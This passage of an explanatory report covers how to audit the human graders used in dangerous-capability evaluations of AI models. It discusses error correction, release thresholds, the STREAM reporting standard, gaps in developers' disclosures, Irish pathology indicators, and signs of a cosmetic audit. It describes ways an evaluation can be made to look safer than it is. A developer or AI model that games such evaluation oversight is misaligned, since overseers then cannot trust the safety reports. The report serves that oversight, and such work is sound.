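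The correction also assumes that graders make errors on live work at the same rate as on the test items. Test sets usually contain extra borderline cases, which cause more false alarms. If the graders wrongly flag 5% of safe test items but only 2% of safe live replies, the true rate in this example is 9.2%, not the 5% that the correction gives. The auditor should therefore re-weight the error rates to match live work. The error rates must also come from the same grading procedure as the headline number, so rates for single graders cannot correct grades that a panel has revised.

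A developer that wants a lower number has a reason to prefer a high estimate of false alarms, so the auditor should choose the method in advance and publish the observed rate, the corrected rate and the interval.

### When a threshold decides

Suppose the developer has promised to release the model only if fewer than 6% of replies are dangerous. The observed rate of 8.25% is above that limit. The corrected rate of 5% is below it, but its interval runs from 0% to 10%, so the true rate could be on either side. If the developer has to show that the model is safe, the whole interval should be below 6%. Narrowing it that much with these graders and no panel would take about 20,000 graded replies, 10,000 safe test items and 200 dangerous ones, so it is better to work out the sample sizes before the evaluation starts.

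The limit may need correcting too. If someone chose the 6% limit by looking at uncorrected rates for older models, comparing a corrected rate with it is misleading.

Real results can fall very close to a threshold. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treated a score above 0.80 on long virology tasks as notable, and the model scored 0.802 on one of them. The company reported the highest score from several versions of the model to estimate the ceiling of the model's abilities. This is cautious, but the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Little depended on the result, since Anthropic was already applying the relevant safeguards.

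Thresholds that require a perfect score are especially sensitive to grading errors. On the DNA-screening test described earlier, Anthropic's lower level of concern required success with all ten pathogens, and Opus 5 succeeded with seven. Anthropic acknowledged that parts of the score vary between models because of how the grading works, but the threshold makes no allowance for this. If the scoring correctly recognised each success 95% of the time, a model that succeeded with all ten would get full credit only 60% of the time.

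### Verdicts without a rate

Often an evaluation produces no rate that could be corrected for grader error. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 could not replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons, although it scored about as well as Mythos 5, or slightly better, on automated evaluations. Part of the evidence came from three attempts at a 24-hour protein-design project. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs in its one run, while Opus 5 delivered 17 in one run and none in the other. Three runs are enough to reveal a weakness but too few to show how often it occurs. The Mythos 5.1 decision raised a similar problem because it depended on a handful of experts' ratings.

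An auditor can still test how easily the verdict could have changed. Suppose nine experts give uplift grades of 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3, and a median of 2 would trigger new safeguards. The median is 1, but it would be 2 if one of the four experts who gave a 1 had given a 2. If these nine are representative of a large pool of experts, another nine drawn at random from it would have a median of at least 2 about 37% of the time. The developer should publish that figure with the verdict.

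The developer should also state in advance what evidence would lead to the opposite conclusion.

### What STREAM requires

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, covers this last point and many others. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and settled on 28 criteria for reports of chemical and biological tests. A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion and half a point for meeting the minimum. Three criteria concern human graders:

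| Subject | Minimum | Full credit also requires |
|---|---|---|
| Graders | Qualifications and affiliations | How many there were, how the developer recruited them, and any training |
| Process | An outline of the instructions and rubric, and whether grading was blind | Independent graders per item, and how disputes were settled |
| Agreement | Whether agreement was high | A statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha, or a description of the disagreements if there are too few items for one |

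A developer can withhold sensitive details if an independent body sees them and vouches for them in the report.

McCaslin and colleagues provide sample texts to illustrate good reporting. In them, three blinded graders spend eight minutes scoring each answer and reach an alpha of 0.81. These figures are invented, so they can't be cited as typical. The imaginary graders also discuss their disputes for 15 minutes and drop the 7% of responses on which they cannot agree, which is a poor model to copy.

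STREAM's criteria for human graders have other gaps. A developer can earn half a point by writing that agreement was high, and full credit by reporting a single statistic that may mislead when dangerous responses are rare. None of the three criteria requires the graders' error rate on items with known answers, so a developer whose graders shared a misconception could still earn full marks. McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM measures the quality of reporting, not of the evaluation.

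The first version also covers only benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks), leaving out red-teaming and uplift trials, where experts do much of the grading. For such studies, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends describing participants' biology expertise and their experience with the model. That is useful, but it doesn't replace a description of the people who grade the results.

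### What developers disclose

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report and another eight were at best partly met. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question and stating what would have changed the conclusion.

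Individual tests scored lower than this combined score suggests. The best-reported test for Opus 4 at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria, the best for o3 met 11 of 20, and the best for Gemini met 5 of 19. These counts cover all kinds of reporting, so they do not show how well the developers described human graders.

An easier test format can hide a model's improvement. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test with one correct choice per question. On a harder version, which required finding every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

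Reed and colleagues took sensible precautions with their grading. Two of them independently assessed most of the tests, all three discussed the disagreements, and they invited the companies to object. But they do not give an agreement statistic in the main text, and all three had helped to write STREAM.

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, compared seven developers and found that only Anthropic had reported a human uplift trial. The institute's summary of the trial identifies the consulting firm Deloitte as the grader and refers to a detailed rubric, but does not give the number of graders or their level of agreement. According to the institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Meta reported expert-designed tests and red-teaming without details.

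These comparisons are more than a year old, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was improving. The Opus 5 system card is fairly detailed about its automated tests. For a task on designing RNA sequences, Anthropic reported the number of attempts, the time limits and a human comparison group of 57 people. It also introduced new measures but kept its original thresholds tied to the old ones, so it could not move the thresholds by changing the measure. But Anthropic ran no uplift trials or expert red-teaming for Opus 5 because it did not consider the model more capable than Mythos 5. STREAM's criteria for human graders therefore apply to little in the card's biology results.

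Readers could find such gaps more easily if developers used a common format. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a tool that combines information about 5,816 models and 101,843 results and flags missing documentation. With separate fields for the number of graders, whether they were blinded and how often they agreed, readers could easily see which developers left them blank.

### Ireland's published indicators

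Pathologists have more practice than AI safety evaluators at reporting their own reliability. The College of American Pathologists advises departments to periodically monitor and document the results of case review. They can record what share of cases gets a second read, track amended reports and compare early diagnoses with later ones. Each department should revise its targets as its workload and staff change.

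Ireland's Faculty of Pathology launched a national programme in 2009 to compare laboratories against shared targets. The Royal College of Physicians of Ireland's *National Histopathology Quality Improvement Programme* page describes Ireland as the first country able to report national measures of this kind. Hospitals appear under code numbers.

One set of indicators concerns frozen sections, which pathologists read while the patient is still in surgery. Laboratories later compare the rapid diagnosis with the one from permanent slides. The National Histopathology QI Programme gives averages for 2024, but pooling the individual cases gives a different picture:

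| Frozen sections, 2024 | Published average | All cases pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid and final diagnoses agreed | 96.8% | 98.6% |
| Pathologist postponed the diagnosis | 6.7% | 1.5% |
| Result within 20 minutes | 68.1% | 81% |

The published figures average the results of hospitals with very different caseloads. One hospital had a single case and postponed it, and that case accounts for more than five of the 6.7 percentage points. When the cases are pooled, Ireland misses only its target for speed. An AI developer that averages error rates across graders could make the same mistake if one grader scored only a few items. Because the Irish programme publishes the number of cases at each hospital, anyone can redo the calculation.

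Some targets are too easy to meet. The National Histopathology QI Programme reported that agreement at team meetings in 2024 was between 99.4% and 99.9% for each type of specimen, against a target of 95%. As explained earlier, those figures include completed reviews as well as agreements.

Other results are disappointing. The National Histopathology QI Programme reports that cancer centres completed an average of 52.3% of small biopsies by the fifth day, against a target of 80%, and one centre completed only 32.7%. Publishing such figures gives readers some reason to trust the better results.

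### A completed audit record

An AI developer could put the main results of a grading audit on one page. Everything in this example is invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evaluation | 2,000 replies from "Model X" to users who mention suicide |
| Rule, fixed before grading | Release only if the whole 95% interval for dangerous replies is below 6% |
| Graders | Six psychiatrists; an outside institute chose them and paid each a fixed fee |
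| Training | Two hours, using replies that were not in the evaluation |
| Blinding | Model names hidden; graders guessed the right model out of three 35% of the time |
| First grades | One grader per reply; 165 rated dangerous (8.25%) |
| Hidden test items | 14 of 20 dangerous items caught; 190 of 200 safe items cleared |
| Source of test items | Earlier live replies, with safe items in the same mix as live work |
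| Reference grades | Three other psychiatrists; no consensus on nine further items, listed separately |
| Random second reads | 200, all blind: 5 dangerous to both, 173 safe to both, 22 disputed |
| Agreement | 89%; kappa 0.25; AC1 0.87; agreement on the dangerous class 31% |
| Disputes | A third blind grader rated 4 of the 22 dangerous; no replies dropped |
| Timing | All second reads finished six days before the release decision |
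| Corrected rate | 5%, with a 95% interval of about 0% to 10% |
| Verdict | Not shown to be below 6%; release postponed |
| Next step | A panel re-reads all 165 flagged replies; 80 more dangerous test items |

The corrected rate uses the first grades because the hidden test items measured the accuracy of single graders. The third grader's decisions are recorded but do not change the headline number. A fuller report would include the rubric, each grader's results under a code number, and the calculations.

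### Signs that an audit is for show

A developer could fill in every line of this record and still learn nothing. Some warning signs are visible from outside:

- The developer gives only percent agreement, although nearly all the responses were safe.
- It measured agreement after graders had discussed their disputes or dropped them.
- Second readers saw only the responses that the first graders called dangerous.
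- The test items were so obvious that every grader got nearly all of them right.
- The developer corrects the result for false alarms but not for missed dangers.
- The second reads took place after the release.
- Several audits in a row changed no grades.

Any one of these may have an innocent explanation. For instance, an audit of very simple grading might find nothing that needs changing. But a developer should be able to give the explanation and the counts that support it.

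Control over publication is another sign. SecureBio does not let developers redact its results to hide unfavourable findings, and when it withholds something itself, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions. A favourable audit is much less convincing if the contract lets the developer choose which findings appear.

The developer can also test the audit by having someone outside the audit team secretly change 50 grades to wrong ones. If second readers re-read a random 10% of all grades and recognise 70% of the planted mistakes they see, they should find three or four. The chance that they would find none is only about 3%. Whoever planted the mistakes must restore the original grades before anyone calculates the result.
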